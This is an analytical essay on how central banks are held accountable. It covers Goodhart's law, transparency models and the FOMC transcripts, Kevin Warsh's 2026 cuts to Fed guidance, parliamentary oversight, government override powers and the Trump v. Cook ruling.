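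Governor Andrew Bailey proposes describing both price stability and financial stability as protecting the value of money. Price stability protects what a pound will buy, and financial stability ensures that a pound in one bank account is worth the same as a pound in another. Biagio Bossone, an adviser to central banks, welcomes the idea in OMFIF's *Governor Andrew Bailey's rethink of central bank independence needs one more step*. He would go further and treat central bank money as the foundation of the payments system, so that protecting the system becomes part of a single task.

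A common description might help to defend independence, but it wouldn't make the central bank easier to supervise. Bank deposits keep their full face value until the day a bank fails, so a measure based on that value would show no problem while a crisis was building. Bailey himself leaves open whether sound money is enough, since much lending now takes place outside banks.

### Goodhart's law

A legislature could replace a mandate that is too vague with a more precise number. Governments tried something like this in the 1970s and 1980s, when they set targets for the growth of the money supply (the cash and bank deposits that people hold).

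The idea came from an equation that Bailey also uses, MV = PY. M is the quantity of money, V is its velocity (how many times a year people spend each pound), P is the price level and Y is the economy's output. It follows that money growth plus velocity growth roughly equals inflation plus output growth. If velocity is steady and output grows by 2% a year, money growth of 6% means inflation of 4%. To lower inflation, a central bank would only have to slow money growth, and anyone could check whether it had.

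Velocity had been steady enough for this to look promising. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, warned that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. This warning became known as Goodhart's law.

In Britain, for example, the Bank of England from 1973 at times penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, a scheme that bankers called the corset. Banks responded by arranging credit through bills that didn't count as deposits. The measured money supply grew more slowly, but companies could still borrow. When the government abolished the corset in 1980, this business returned to the banks' books, and the money supply grew far faster than the 7 to 11% the government had announced. That growth implied that inflation would rise, but it fell from about 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983.

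The United States had a similar problem without any evasion. Banks across the country could pay interest on current accounts from 1981, so people moved savings into them. The narrow measure of money rose, but people weren't planning to spend more, so velocity fell. If velocity falls by 4% in the example above, money growth of 6% produces no inflation. The Fed stopped relying on that measure in 1982. Changes in banking law and falling interest rates explain much of the breakdown, so it is hard to say how much of it the targets caused.

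A measure can also stop predicting inflation because a central bank uses it well. Milton Friedman compared this to a house with a good thermostat. The boiler burns more fuel on cold days, but the indoor temperature stays the same, so the two appear unrelated. Similarly, if a central bank adjusts the money supply to offset every other influence on prices, inflation stays steady however much money growth varies.

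An inflation target is less exposed to Goodhart's law, because inflation is close to what the public cares about and a separate statistics office usually measures it. A central bank can't relabel prices the way British banks relabelled loans. Governments can still distort the figure, for instance by capping energy bills, which lowers measured inflation while the cap lasts.

Financial regulation is more vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Since 2008 regulators have demanded more capital from banks, and private investment funds in the United States now lend more than $1 trillion, often to risky borrowers. Some bankers say this proves the rules are too strict. Bailey disagrees, because depositors rely on banks to return their money in full, while investors in private funds accept that they may lose some. Both views are compatible with Goodhart's law, since safer banks don't guarantee a safer financial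 system if risky lending moves elsewhere.

This history is also a strong argument for discretion. At the start of the pandemic in 2020, frightened firms drew on their credit lines and hoarded the cash. The money supply rose, while velocity and output fell sharply. A law that fixed the growth of the money supply would have required central banks to withdraw money during a panic.

### How far a legislature can fill the gaps

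Defenders of delegation can reply that the legislature wanted to hand over discretion over means. Van 't Klooster largely accepts this. A parliament that tried to settle every choice in advance would lose the benefit of delegating and would still face new choices. But he objects to leaving the old mandates almost unchanged when the tools and goals have changed so much. The defenders' reply is a good reason to let a central bank decide the size of a rate rise, but it doesn't explain why the bank should choose which companies get cheaper credit.

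The European cases suggest that courts are better at obtaining reasons than at drawing a firm boundary, but a government can fill some gaps in a mandate as they appear. When the Bank of England began quantitative easing in 2009, the chancellor authorised the purchases in an exchange of letters and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses. An elected politician thus decided how much risk taxpayers would bear, while the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee still decided what monetary policy required. The arrangement is imperfect because a chancellor gains from cheap government borrowing. It would also be hard to copy in the euro area, where no single government could sign such a letter.

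Central banks could also restrain themselves. In *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*, a lecture in honour of Goodhart, Isabel Schnabel (2026) urged them to stay firmly within their mandates. Schnabel sits on the ECB's Executive Board, so her advice on bond purchases would limit her own institution. She supports purchases that stop a market panic but wants a higher bar for using them to stimulate the economy, because the benefits tend to shrink as the central bank buys more. The drawbacks have also become clearer, including losses for taxpayers when interest rates rose.

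Schnabel's argument about climate change shows how little self-restraint does to limit what a central bank takes on. Critics accuse central banks of taking on a task that belongs to governments. She answers that the subject is already within the mandate, because floods and droughts affect food prices and climate risks threaten banks. She may be right, but the same reasoning would cover almost anything that affects prices, and it leaves the central bank to decide where to stop.

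The Fed's approach to climate has changed while the law stayed the same. During Donald Trump's first term, it stayed out of an international network of central banks working on climate risk. It moved to join soon after Joe Biden's election and left in January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office. A legislature that wants a lasting answer on climate has to write one into the mandate, which in the euro area would mean changing the treaty.

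## What central banks publish, and what publication does

Because a mandate leaves many choices to the committee, outsiders rely on what it publishes to learn how it made them. For most of its history the Fed published very little. Before 1994 it didn't even announce changes in interest rates, so traders had to work them out from its dealings in the money market. Its first statement, on 4 February 1994, announced the first rate rise in five years, and American share prices fell by 2.4% that day, according to *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026).

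Over the next three decades the Fed added named votes, faster minutes, forecasts and press conferences. In June 2026 a new chair, Kevin Warsh, began to withdraw some of these. Economic theory partly supports this, because publication can mislead readers and change how a committee talks in private.

### Five kinds of disclosure

*Central Bank Transparency* (2002), by the economist Petra Geraats, sorts disclosure by the stage of policymaking it reveals: goals, the data and models behind forecasts, deliberation, decisions, and execution. Hints about the next decision count as disclosure of decisions, and reports of unexpected events that disrupted policy count as disclosure of execution. In late 2026 the three largest Western central banks published the following.

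| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | A yearly statement of goals and strategy, with the 2% target | The Treasury's yearly notice, with the 2% target | A strategy statement, with the 2% target |
| Data and models | Members' anonymous forecasts each quarter, staff forecasts after about five years | Forecasts each quarter | Staff forecasts each quarter |
| Deliberation | Minutes after three weeks without speakers' names, transcripts with names after about five years | Minutes on the day of the decision, transcripts of the final meetings after eight years | An account after about four weeks, without names |
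| Decisions | Same day, with named votes | Same day, with named votes | Same day, without votes |
| Execution | Results of market operations, a weekly balance sheet, and the names of trading partners after about two years | Results of market operations and a weekly balance sheet | Results of market operations and a weekly balance sheet |

The three central banks differ most in what they reveal about deliberation. Since November 2025 the Bank of England's minutes have included a signed explanation from each member. The Fed's minutes indicate roughly how many members held a view but not which ones. After the meeting of 27 and 28 October 2026, for example, the public learned at once that Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack had voted for a higher rate. Three weeks later it learned that "some" members had supported a rise, as WFTV's *Fed minutes* (2026) reported, but it won't learn who the others were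 for years.

The ECB does not disclose how its Governing Council votes or which members took which position. The council includes the heads of more than 20 national central banks, and a government that knew how its governor had voted could press that governor to vote differently. The EU treaty forbids such pressure, but secrecy probably protects governors better than the ban does. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell which members have repeatedly been wrong.

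### What a published forecast lets outsiders check

*Inflation Forecast Targeting* (Svensson, 1996) proposed that legislators judge a rate decision by the central bank's own forecast, since they can't reliably judge it by its results.

In his simplest model, a change in the policy rate affects output after one year and inflation after two. The forecast of inflation two years ahead is then

forecast = a₁π + a₂y + a₃x − a₄i

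where π is current inflation, y is output relative to normal, x is any outside influence on the economy and i is the policy rate. The four a's measure how strongly each one affects future inflation. The committee can't change π, y or x today, so it should move i until the forecast equals the target. If the forecast is 3%, the target is 2% and a₄ is 0.5, the policy rate is two percentage points too low, and anyone who can read the forecast can see that immediately.

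Actual inflation two years later will still differ from the target, but only because of shocks that arrived too late for the committee to offset. A published forecast therefore helps a legislature judge whether poor policy or such shocks caused a miss.

Publication also reveals part of the political choice that a 2% target leaves open. Svensson shows that a central bank that cares only about inflation should aim to return it to target as soon as its tools allow. The more the bank also cares about output, the more gradual the return should be. When the Bank of England forecast in November 2026 that inflation would not reach 2% until 2029, members of parliament could ask whether protecting jobs justified such a slow return.

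The weakness is that the central bank writes the forecast it is judged by. A committee reluctant to raise rates could predict that inflation will fall on its own. If the bank also publishes its data and models, outside economists can check the prediction and, over several years, see whether the errors lean in one direction. But an honest forecast can still be badly wrong. The Fed's policy in mid-2021 would have passed Svensson's test, because its policymakers did not foresee the inflation that followed.

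### When people listen too closely

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin made the best-known argument against publication in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). Investors and firms want to judge the economy correctly, but many of them also want to do what others are doing. A trader who buys a bond hoping to resell it needs other traders to want it next month. Each person has some private knowledge, such as the state of a firm's order book, and everyone also hears the central bank. The central bank's view is evidence about the economy and, because everyone has heard it, about what others are thinking. People therefore rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, and if it is wrong, they all make the same mistake.

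The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let α be the precision of the central bank's announcement, β the precision of each person's private knowledge, and r, between 0 and 1, the importance people attach to matching others as opposed to being right. People then give the announcement a weight of

α / [α + (1 − r)β]

although the most accurate estimate would give it only α/(α + β). The average squared error of their judgements is

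[α + (1 − r)²β] / [α + (1 − r)β]²

With β = 1 and r = 0.75, the results are as follows.

| Precision of the announcement (α) | Weight people give it | Weight it deserves | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 0.22 |

A precise announcement is much better than silence, even though people rely on it too much, but a very imprecise one is worse than silence because people give it three times the weight it deserves.

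In a 2006 comment, Svensson argued that the model favours publication. Differentiating the formula for the error shows that a slightly more precise announcement does harm only if α/β is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is at most 1/8, when r is 0.75. The central bank's information would have to be less than one-eighth as precise as what a typical person already knows, so its typical error would be more than 2.8 times as large. People would also have to care more about matching others than about being right.

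The two conditions seem unlikely to hold together. Christina and David Romer found in 2000 that the Fed staff had forecast inflation better than commercial forecasters, who presumably know more about inflation than most of the public does.

The figure of eight applies to improving an existing announcement. The choice between making an announcement and staying silent is more evenly balanced. In the table, an announcement half as precise as private knowledge is no better than silence, and in general publication reduces the error only if α is greater than (2r − 1)β. But Svensson also showed that an announcement at least as precise as private knowledge is always better than silence.

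*Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2005) makes a separate argument, which starts from the fact that central banks study market prices to find out what investors know. If investors mostly repeat the central bank's published opinion, prices contain less new information, and the central bank knows less than if it had not published. Svensson's calculation doesn't answer this objection, because it treats the precision of the central bank's information as fixed. The size of the effect is an empirical question, but the argument is a respectable reason for a central bank to be careful about forecasting its own decisions.

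### What happened when FOMC members learned of the transcripts

Publication also affects the people whose words are published. The best evidence comes from a mistake about record-keeping at the Fed.

Until 1976 the FOMC kept a detailed record of its discussions and released it after five years. It stopped keeping the record that year, while a law student was suing for faster access to its decisions. Staff kept taping the meetings to help them write minutes. Most members believed that staff then simply recorded over the tapes, but staff transcribed them first. In October 1993, while House Banking Committee chairman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed for its records, Alan Greenspan told his colleagues that the transcripts existed. The FOMC soon agreed to release them after five years.

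Until that October, members thought nobody would ever read their exact words, but afterwards they knew that historians, journalists and future employers would. Because the Fed released the older transcripts too, researchers can compare what members said before and after.

For *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage read transcripts of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting meetings from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with the interest rate that Greenspan proposed. Official votes would have missed most of the disagreement. Meade's earlier work on the transcripts had found that members voiced disagreement about 30% of the time but cast a dissenting vote only 7.5% of the time. Meade and Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement during the discussion after 1993.

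A simple comparison of the two periods has a weakness, because other things changed in the 1990s. The economy was doing well and Greenspan's reputation was growing, either of which might have discouraged members from arguing with him.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat addressed part of this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) by comparing new committee members with veterans. They reasoned that newcomers have reputations to build, whereas veterans have less to gain or lose from a transcript, so if publication matters, it should change newcomers' behaviour more. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a calmer economy. It doesn't fully remove the effect of Greenspan's growing reputation, which may have intimidated newcomers more.

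They used a computer to sort the words spoken at about 150 meetings into 40 topics, according to which words tended to occur together. They then looked separately at the two main parts of each meeting, when members discuss the economy and when they discuss what to do about it. In the first part, newcomers covered more topics after 1993 and cited more figures, which suggests that they prepared better. In the second part, they spoke less often and asked fewer questions.

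To find out which effect was stronger, Hansen, McMahon and Prat measured influence much as Google's original search engine ranked web pages. They counted members as influential if others, especially other influential members, later took up their topics. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, and the paper concludes that better preparation outweighed greater conformity. This is useful evidence, but it concerns what the committee talked about, and a newcomer could persuade everyone to discuss house prices without improving the decision on interest rates.

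Members changed how they spoke even with a five-year delay before publication, which is long enough for traders to lose interest in most rate decisions.

### Why seeing a vote can be worse than seeing its result

Prat had already proposed a theory of this kind of conformity in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). He considered an expert who wants to seem competent, and distinguished information about what the expert did from information about how it turned out.

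Suppose holding interest rates is the right decision at seven meetings out of ten and raising them is right at the other three. Half of the committee's members are able and always know which decision is right. The others are right half the time, and nobody, including the members themselves, knows which members are able. A member who follows their own judgement has a 75% chance of being right, compared with 70% for one who always votes to hold.

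If outsiders learn only whether the decision turned out well, a good result raises their estimate of the chance that the member is able from 50% to 67%, and a bad one lowers it to zero. Members look most able by being right as often as possible, so they follow their own judgement.

Now suppose that outsiders see the vote but not how the decision turns out. If members follow their own judgement, the able ones vote to hold 70% of the time and the others 50%. The chance that a member is able therefore rises to 58% after a vote to hold and falls to 38% after a vote to raise rates. This gives a member who thinks rates should go up a reason to vote to hold. If everyone votes to hold, the decision is right only 70% of the time, and outsiders learn nothing about who is able.

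In this example, the harm comes from outsiders judging a member's vote before they know the result. If they could see both, they could judge whether the member was right, and there would be no harm. The harm also depends on one choice looking cleverer than the other. If holding and raising were equally likely to be right, neither vote would improve a member's reputation.

This is an argument for publishing transcripts after a delay, when readers know how things turned out. It is harder to apply to votes, because a legislature would have to wait years for the results. And named votes don't seem to have silenced dissent everywhere. Bank of England committee members vote against the majority fairly often, perhaps because Parliament expects each member to have their own view, so always agreeing might look like a lack of ability.

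### Separating inquiry from advocacy

In 2014 the Bank of England faced the question of whether to publish transcripts of its meetings, after MPs objected that it was destroying the recordings. It asked Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, to review the question. In *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (2014), Warsh distinguished between inquiry, in which members test ideas, admit doubts and change their minds, and advocacy, in which they argue for a position they have already reached.

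The MPC's meetings already followed roughly this pattern. Members debated freely on the first day, then returned on the second to explain their positions and vote. Warsh recommended that the Bank publish transcripts of the second day's meeting but leave the first day's unrecorded. The Bank accepted this and chose to publish the transcripts after eight years. In August 2015, it also began publishing its minutes on the day of the decision instead of about two weeks later.

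The division fits the American evidence quite well. Members prepare their final statements anyway, so a transcript does little harm there, whereas newcomers at the Fed had become more reluctant to join the discussion. But the public record then covers the part of the process least likely to contain a surprise. A historian will be able to read why each member voted for a rise in 2026, but perhaps not which colleague persuaded them.

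### The Fed under Warsh

Warsh became chair of the Fed in May 2026. At his first meeting, in June, the committee cut its statement from 341 words to 132 and dropped forward guidance, the hints about future interest rates that investors had come to rely on. He also withheld his interest-rate projection, so the chart of members' projections showed 18 instead of the usual 19, according to Fortune (2026). He has since shortened the press conferences, and *Warsh Sets Up Five Task Forces* (Cortright, 2026) reported that he wouldn't commit to holding one after every meeting.

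In October, Chairman Warsh announced a change to the FOMC's calendar (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). The committee will still meet eight times a year, but it will set interest rates at only seven meetings in 2027 and, he expects, six in 2028. The other meetings will deal with long-term strategy, and he does not expect a rate vote or a policy statement at the one in 2027.

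The revised calendar of 12 November avoids the 12-week gap between rate decisions that an analyst quoted in The Standard (2026) expected from the change. Its longest gap is ten weeks, from mid-November 2027 to late January 2028. According to ABC Color's *La Fed modifica su calendario y no decidirá sobre tipos* (2026), the strategy meeting will take place on 26 and 27 October 2027 and the next rate decision three weeks later.

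Warsh set out his reasons at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole in August. Mint's *Why US Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh is advocating* quotes him as saying that transparency about future decisions "is not a virtue unto itself". He argued that central banks forecast poorly, and that a committee that announces its next step may feel bound to take it even after conditions change. He said forward guidance should be kept for emergencies. He cited Romer and Romer, who concluded from the inflation of 2021 that guidance can stop a central bank from reacting quickly.

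He also wants investors to study the economy for themselves, because he regards market prices as probably the most important source of information for a central banker. Morris and Shin made a very similar argument in 2005. But Svensson's 1996 paper mentions Michael Woodford's finding that policy can become unstable if a central bank bases it on other people's forecasts, and those people base their forecasts on how they expect the bank to respond. Investors who know that the Fed is watching bond prices will try to predict the Fed as well as the economy, whether or not it gives them hints. Silence therefore may not produce the independent information that Warsh wants.

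He is less convincing on accountability. He argued that the public can judge the Fed by whether it delivers stable prices, and called this the only true test of its credibility. Prat's theory also implies that judging results is safer than judging actions. But results arrive after a long delay, so the latest one is a poor measure of the person in charge. American inflation has been above target for more than five years, mostly under his predecessor.

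Critics of the change mostly worry about its effects on markets. Because mortgage rates depend largely on expectations, a hint from the Fed can tighten borrowing conditions before it does anything. George Pearkes, a market strategist, told Rugaber that mortgage rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher without such guidance, though he didn't explain how he reached that figure.

By August the yield on 30-year government bonds had reached its highest level in 19 years. *Investors worry leaner Fed guidance may come at a price* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that some investors linked the rise to confusion about the Fed. Inflation was also well above target, which would push up yields under any chair. But Vishal Khanduja of Morgan Stanley thought fewer meetings and less guidance weren't bad for markets, although he expected prices to jump more when new economic data came out.

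The Fed's October meeting provides better evidence. The committee voted ten to two to hold its rate. According to NDTV Profit's *Fed Minutes Show Almost All Officials Expect More Rate Hikes*, a few members who favoured a rise could have accepted no change if investors had clearly understood that further increases were likely. Governor Christopher Waller then called for a half-point rise in December, twice the usual size, partly because investors could not know whether a smaller one would lead to another in January. For these officials, guidance was a substitute for acting sooner or more sharply. Warsh wants to keep the committee free to respond, but withholding guidance may push some members towards larger moves.

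Fewer rate decisions could add to that pressure. Gerlach (2026), in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, points out that the gap between the current rate and the right one has more time to grow between meetings, so the committee is more likely to change the rate when it meets, and by more. Investors will also pay closer attention to members' speeches between meetings, which is the opposite of what Warsh intends. Gerlach still expects the effects to be small, since the Fed can change rates at a strategy meeting if it has to. William English, a former head of the Fed's monetary affairs division, says in Kelty's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* that a committee that meets very often can explain less because its next step will soon be visible, but that a longer gap calls for more explanation.

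Instead of promising a decision or saying nothing, a central bank can publish a contingency plan that describes how it would respond to different events. David Andolfatto, a former Fed economist, agrees with Warsh about dropping forward guidance but wants the Fed to replace it with such a plan. Warsh has been sceptical of these plans, yet he came fairly close to offering one at Jackson Hole. He said the Fed would have to act unless it was confident that inflation was moving to its goal "clearly and at sufficient speed", and in September the committee raised rates because inflation had not met that standard. Mint's *Kevin Warsh tries being a normal central banker* reports that after the speech two-year borrowing costs rose by about a tenth of a percentage point while ten-year costs hardly moved. That suggests investors understood him, since they seem to have expected higher rates soon without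 becoming more nervous about the distant future. But "sufficient speed" doesn't set a deadline for reaching the goal, and neither does the 2% target.

So far, Warsh has mostly withdrawn information about future decisions, along with one member's forecasts. The Fed still names dissenters on the day of a decision and publishes minutes after three weeks, so it remains more open about deliberation than the ECB. The strategy meetings could change that. Warsh said in October that "it's not obvious" yet what the Fed would publish after them. The five task forces he created to review the Fed's work, including one on communications, had also met out of public view until November, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*.

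Warsh's 2014 review implies that a strategy meeting deserves some privacy because it is a form of inquiry. But the FOMC also interprets its mandate when it sets strategy, for instance by choosing a measure of inflation or deciding whether to make up for past misses. Those choices are more political than the timing of a quarter-point rise, and in July Warsh suggested that the committee might replace its preferred measure of inflation. A legislature can do without hints about December's decision, but it needs to know whether the committee is changing what "2%" means, and why. The Fed could keep the discussion private and still publish its conclusions, the arguments for and against them, and the names of anyone who disagreed.

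### What the law requires

Warsh could make these changes without asking Congress because American law requires the Fed to publish much less than it does. The Federal Reserve Act requires the FOMC to meet at least four times a year and, as Gerlach notes, doesn't specify how many of those meetings must set interest rates. The legal minimums in Britain and the euro area are also lower than current practice, though they protect different things.

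| | What the law requires | What the central bank could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | A weekly balance sheet, a report to Congress twice a year, a yearly record of policy votes and the reasons for them, and the names of trading partners after about two years | Same-day statements and votes, press conferences, members' forecasts, minutes after three weeks, transcripts |
| Bank of England | A prompt statement of each decision, minutes within six weeks showing how each member voted, and a quarterly report | Press conferences, same-day minutes, members' signed explanations, transcripts |
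| ECB | A weekly balance sheet, quarterly reports and an annual report | Press conferences, staff forecasts, accounts of its meetings |

The British rules do the most to protect disclosure of how the committee reached its decision. A governor who wanted to conceal votes would need Parliament to amend the Bank of England Act 1998. The Act also requires the quarterly report to indicate how the Bank expects to approach its objectives, so a governor couldn't stop talking about the future altogether. The Act even sets the number of meetings. When the Bank wanted to cut them from twelve a year to eight, Parliament had to change the law, which it did in 2016.

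US law requires the Fed to publish its votes and the reasons for them, but only in a yearly report. The Fed could legally stop publishing them on the day of each decision, and Congress might then have to wait until the following year to read those for a January decision. The Fed's chair would still have to answer questions at hearings in the meantime. The Fed must also send Congress a report twice a year that discusses the economic outlook, but the 19 members don't have to publish their own forecasts.

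The ECB's position is almost the reverse of Britain's. Its statute makes the Governing Council's proceedings confidential and lets the council decide whether to publish the outcome. The meeting accounts it has released since 2015 are therefore voluntary, and the European Parliament cannot order it to disclose how each member voted.

Courts give the public only limited help. In the law student's case against the FOMC, the US Supreme Court accepted in 1979 that the committee could delay releasing its instructions to traders if immediate release would seriously harm monetary policy. Freedom-of-information law also applies only to existing records, so it doesn't oblige the FOMC to keep making transcripts, and the committee has stopped keeping a detailed record once before.

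## Testimony, override and dismissal

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into information, questioning and consequences. A central bank's published votes and minutes provide only the information. The questions usually come from a committee of the legislature.

Bovens's definition of accountability requires only that consequences be possible. A parliament that hears a convincing explanation and leaves everyone in office has still held the central bank to account, provided that somebody could have acted on a bad explanation. The power to act often lies with someone other than the questioners. British MPs question the governor of the Bank of England, but the government appoints the governor and sets the inflation target. Members of Congress question the chair of the Fed, but short of impeachment, only the president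 can dismiss a Fed governor.

### Hearings and open letters

The Humphrey-Hawkins Act of 1978 required the Fed to report to Congress twice a year, at first on its planned ranges for the growth of money and credit. When that requirement lapsed in 2000, Congress replaced it with a requirement that the chair testify in person twice a year. In practice the chair testifies to a committee of each house both times. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee questions the governor and other MPC members several times a year, and the ECB's president appears before the European Parliament's economic committee about once a quarter.

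In Britain, the governor must also write an open letter to the chancellor if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target. The letter explains why inflation is off target, what the MPC is doing about it and how long it expects the gap to last. If inflation is still that far from target three months later, the governor must write again. The chancellor's reply is also public. The first exchange took place in April 2007, after inflation had reached 3.1%.

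The letter suits a committee that has to deal with supply shocks. The governor must explain a missed target but faces no automatic penalty, so the MPC can let inflation rise after a jump in oil prices if it can justify doing so. The drawback is that a governor can keep writing letters for years with no further consequence.

Fraccaroli, Giovannini and Jamet (2020), in *Central banks in parliaments*, used text analysis to identify the topics and tone of hearings at which politicians questioned the Fed, the Bank of England and the ECB between 1999 and 2019. The central bank's legal objectives were the main influence on what a hearing covered, and the tone was more negative when inflation was further from its target. This suggests that politicians were doing roughly the job the law gives them. But price stability came up less when unemployment was high, and the tone also worsened when the economy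 was more uncertain, which a central bank can't always prevent. The tone of a question also doesn't show whether it was a good one.

In *Deliberative Accountability in Parliamentary Committees* (2022), Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey studied the exchanges in British parliamentary hearings on monetary policy, financial stability and the government's budget. Hearings with Bank of England officials were less partisan than those with Treasury ministers. This is mildly encouraging for delegation, since MPs seem readier to discuss reasons with an expert than with a political opponent. It could also mean that MPs defer to the expert.

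A committee can have some effect even without formal powers. In March 2017 the Treasury Committee reported that Charlotte Hogg, a new deputy governor, had failed to tell the Bank of England about her brother's senior job at Barclays, and that she fell short of the professional competence the post required. The committee couldn't dismiss her, but she resigned the same day. Members of the European Parliament have less leverage, because they can neither dismiss the ECB's president nor amend the treaty that contains the ECB's mandate.

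### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The worst overshoot since these arrangements began came after the pandemic. Inflation peaked in mid to late 2022, at 9.1% in the United States, 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain.

The Bank of England repeatedly explained why inflation was high. Governor Bailey began a new run of open letters in September 2021, and he and his colleagues told MPs that the main causes were energy prices, disrupted supply chains and then Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By May 2023 he was also telling the Treasury Committee that the Bank had big lessons to learn.

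Two outside reviews followed in Britain. In November 2023 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee published *Making an independent Bank of England work better*. The committee supported independence but thought that forecasts of temporary inflation had not been challenged enough because the Bank lacked intellectual diversity. It also found a "democratic deficit", because the Bank's responsibilities had grown faster than Parliament's scrutiny of them. It recommended that Parliament review the Bank's remit and performance every five years.

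The Bank commissioned the other review itself, from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed. His report of April 2024 found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and private forecasters had done about as badly. He attributed much of the error to shocks that no forecaster could reasonably have foreseen. He was more critical of the Bank's software, which was seriously outdated, and its main economic model, which had significant shortcomings. He recommended, among other things, that the Bank publish alternative scenarios and rely less on a single central forecast. The signed explanations that MPC members now publish came out of the Bank's response to the review.

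Bernanke reviewed the Bank's forecasting, so he didn't judge whether the MPC had set the right interest rates. The Lords committee came closer to judging that but had no power to act on its conclusions. Information and questioning had worked fairly well by then, and Bernanke's review improved how the Bank makes its forecasts, but individuals rarely faced consequences.

The Senate confirmed Jerome Powell for a second term as Fed chair in May 2022 by 80 votes to 19, when inflation was above 8%. New Zealand's government reappointed its central bank governor, Adrian Orr, that November with inflation above 7%. Andrew Bailey stayed in office as governor of the Bank of England. Philip Lowe, the governor of Australia's central bank, may be an exception to this pattern. He had said that interest rates would probably not rise until 2024, but his bank began raising them in May 2022. In July 2023 the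 treasurer, Jim Chalmers, chose Lowe's deputy, Michele Bullock, to replace him after seven years, although his two immediate predecessors had each served ten. Chalmers praised Lowe and didn't present the decision as a penalty, so the public can't know whether it was one.

### Telling error from bad luck

Leniency may have been right. Suppose that one committee in five is poor, and that poor committees miss their target badly in one year out of ten and good ones in one year out of twenty. After a bad miss, the chance that the committee is poor rises from 20% to 33%. A legislature that dismissed a committee after every bad miss would dismiss a good one two times out of three.

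An overseer can judge a central bank better by comparing it with others that faced the same shock. Inflation peaks in the United States, Britain and the euro area were within about two percentage points of one another, and New Zealand's inflation reached 7.3% even though its central bank had started raising rates before the other three. This suggests that bad luck played a large part. But a mistake made by every central bank would look the same as bad luck in this comparison. The Lords committee's complaint about a lack of intellectual diversity matters here because economists who trained in the same departments and use similar models are likely to be wrong at the same time.

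The direction of a bank's forecast errors can also suggest bias, but a legislature would need many years of forecasts to establish it this way. Forecasts that look a year ahead overlap, so one surprise in energy prices throws off several of them. Eight quarters therefore contain only about two independent tests. If a bank underestimated inflation in all eight, the probability of doing so by chance would be closer to 1 in 4 than to the 1 in 256 it would be if each forecast were independent.

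A more useful approach is to rerun the forecast with the energy prices that actually occurred. Any remaining error must come from something else, such as the model's treatment of wages or the monetary policy committee's judgement. This requires access to the bank's models and people who can run them. A parliamentary committee with a small staff has neither, so it depends on outside experts. In Britain, the Bank chose the expert.

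### Powers to overrule the bank

Some governments can overrule a central bank's decision without dismissing anyone. In Britain, the Treasury may give the Bank of England directions on monetary policy, after consulting the governor, if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The directions lapse after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after three months even with approval. The Treasury has never used this power.

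Australia's override is broader because its 1959 law doesn't require an emergency. If the government and the central bank's board can't agree, the government can set the policy by formal order and must accept responsibility for it. The treasurer then has to give Parliament the order, the government's reasons and a statement from the board. No Australian government has used this power either.

An independent review recommended in 2023 that Australia abolish the override, and Chalmers proposed a bill to do so. Former treasurers and governors objected that elected politicians should keep the final word. In September 2024 the Greens demanded that Chalmers use the power to force a rate cut in return for their votes on his wider reforms. He refused. Parliament passed the reforms that November but kept the override. Critics can point out that the override attracted political pressure even though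 it was unused. Defenders of the override can reply that the treasurer refused, and that he would have had to put his name to the rate cut and publish the board's objections.

Lohmann's theory implies that an override works only if governments are sufficiently deterred from using it, and these laws deter them mainly through publicity. Canada adopted a similar power after a dispute in 1961, when it had no such procedure. The government disagreed with the central bank's governor, James Coyne, and introduced a bill to declare his post vacant. The Senate rejected the bill, but Coyne resigned anyway. Canadian law now lets the finance minister issue a written, public directive to the bank, so a government that wants a different policy no longer has to try to remove the governor.

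### *Trump v. Cook*

American law has no provision for overriding the Fed's interest rate decisions. Congress can amend the Federal Reserve Act, but a president who dislikes the Fed's rates can only try to persuade its officials or replace them. The president nominates the seven members of the Fed's board, called governors, and the Senate confirms them for staggered terms of up to 14 years, which limits how many seats one president can fill. The president may remove a governor early only "for cause".

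In August 2025 Bill Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, accused Governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud, alleging that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her main residence at the same time. President Trump called for her resignation within half an hour, and five days later he sent her a letter of dismissal. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before. Cook denied the charge and sued.

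On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* that Fed governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Writing for the majority, Chief Justice John Roberts rejected three government arguments, each of which would have left Fed governors with little protection. The first was that courts can't review the president's reasons. The second was that "cause" covers any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. The third was that a court can't keep a governor in office during the case and can at most award back pay later. If that were the law, a president could remove a governor for as long as the litigation lasted, even without a good reason, and the governor's votes would be lost for that time.

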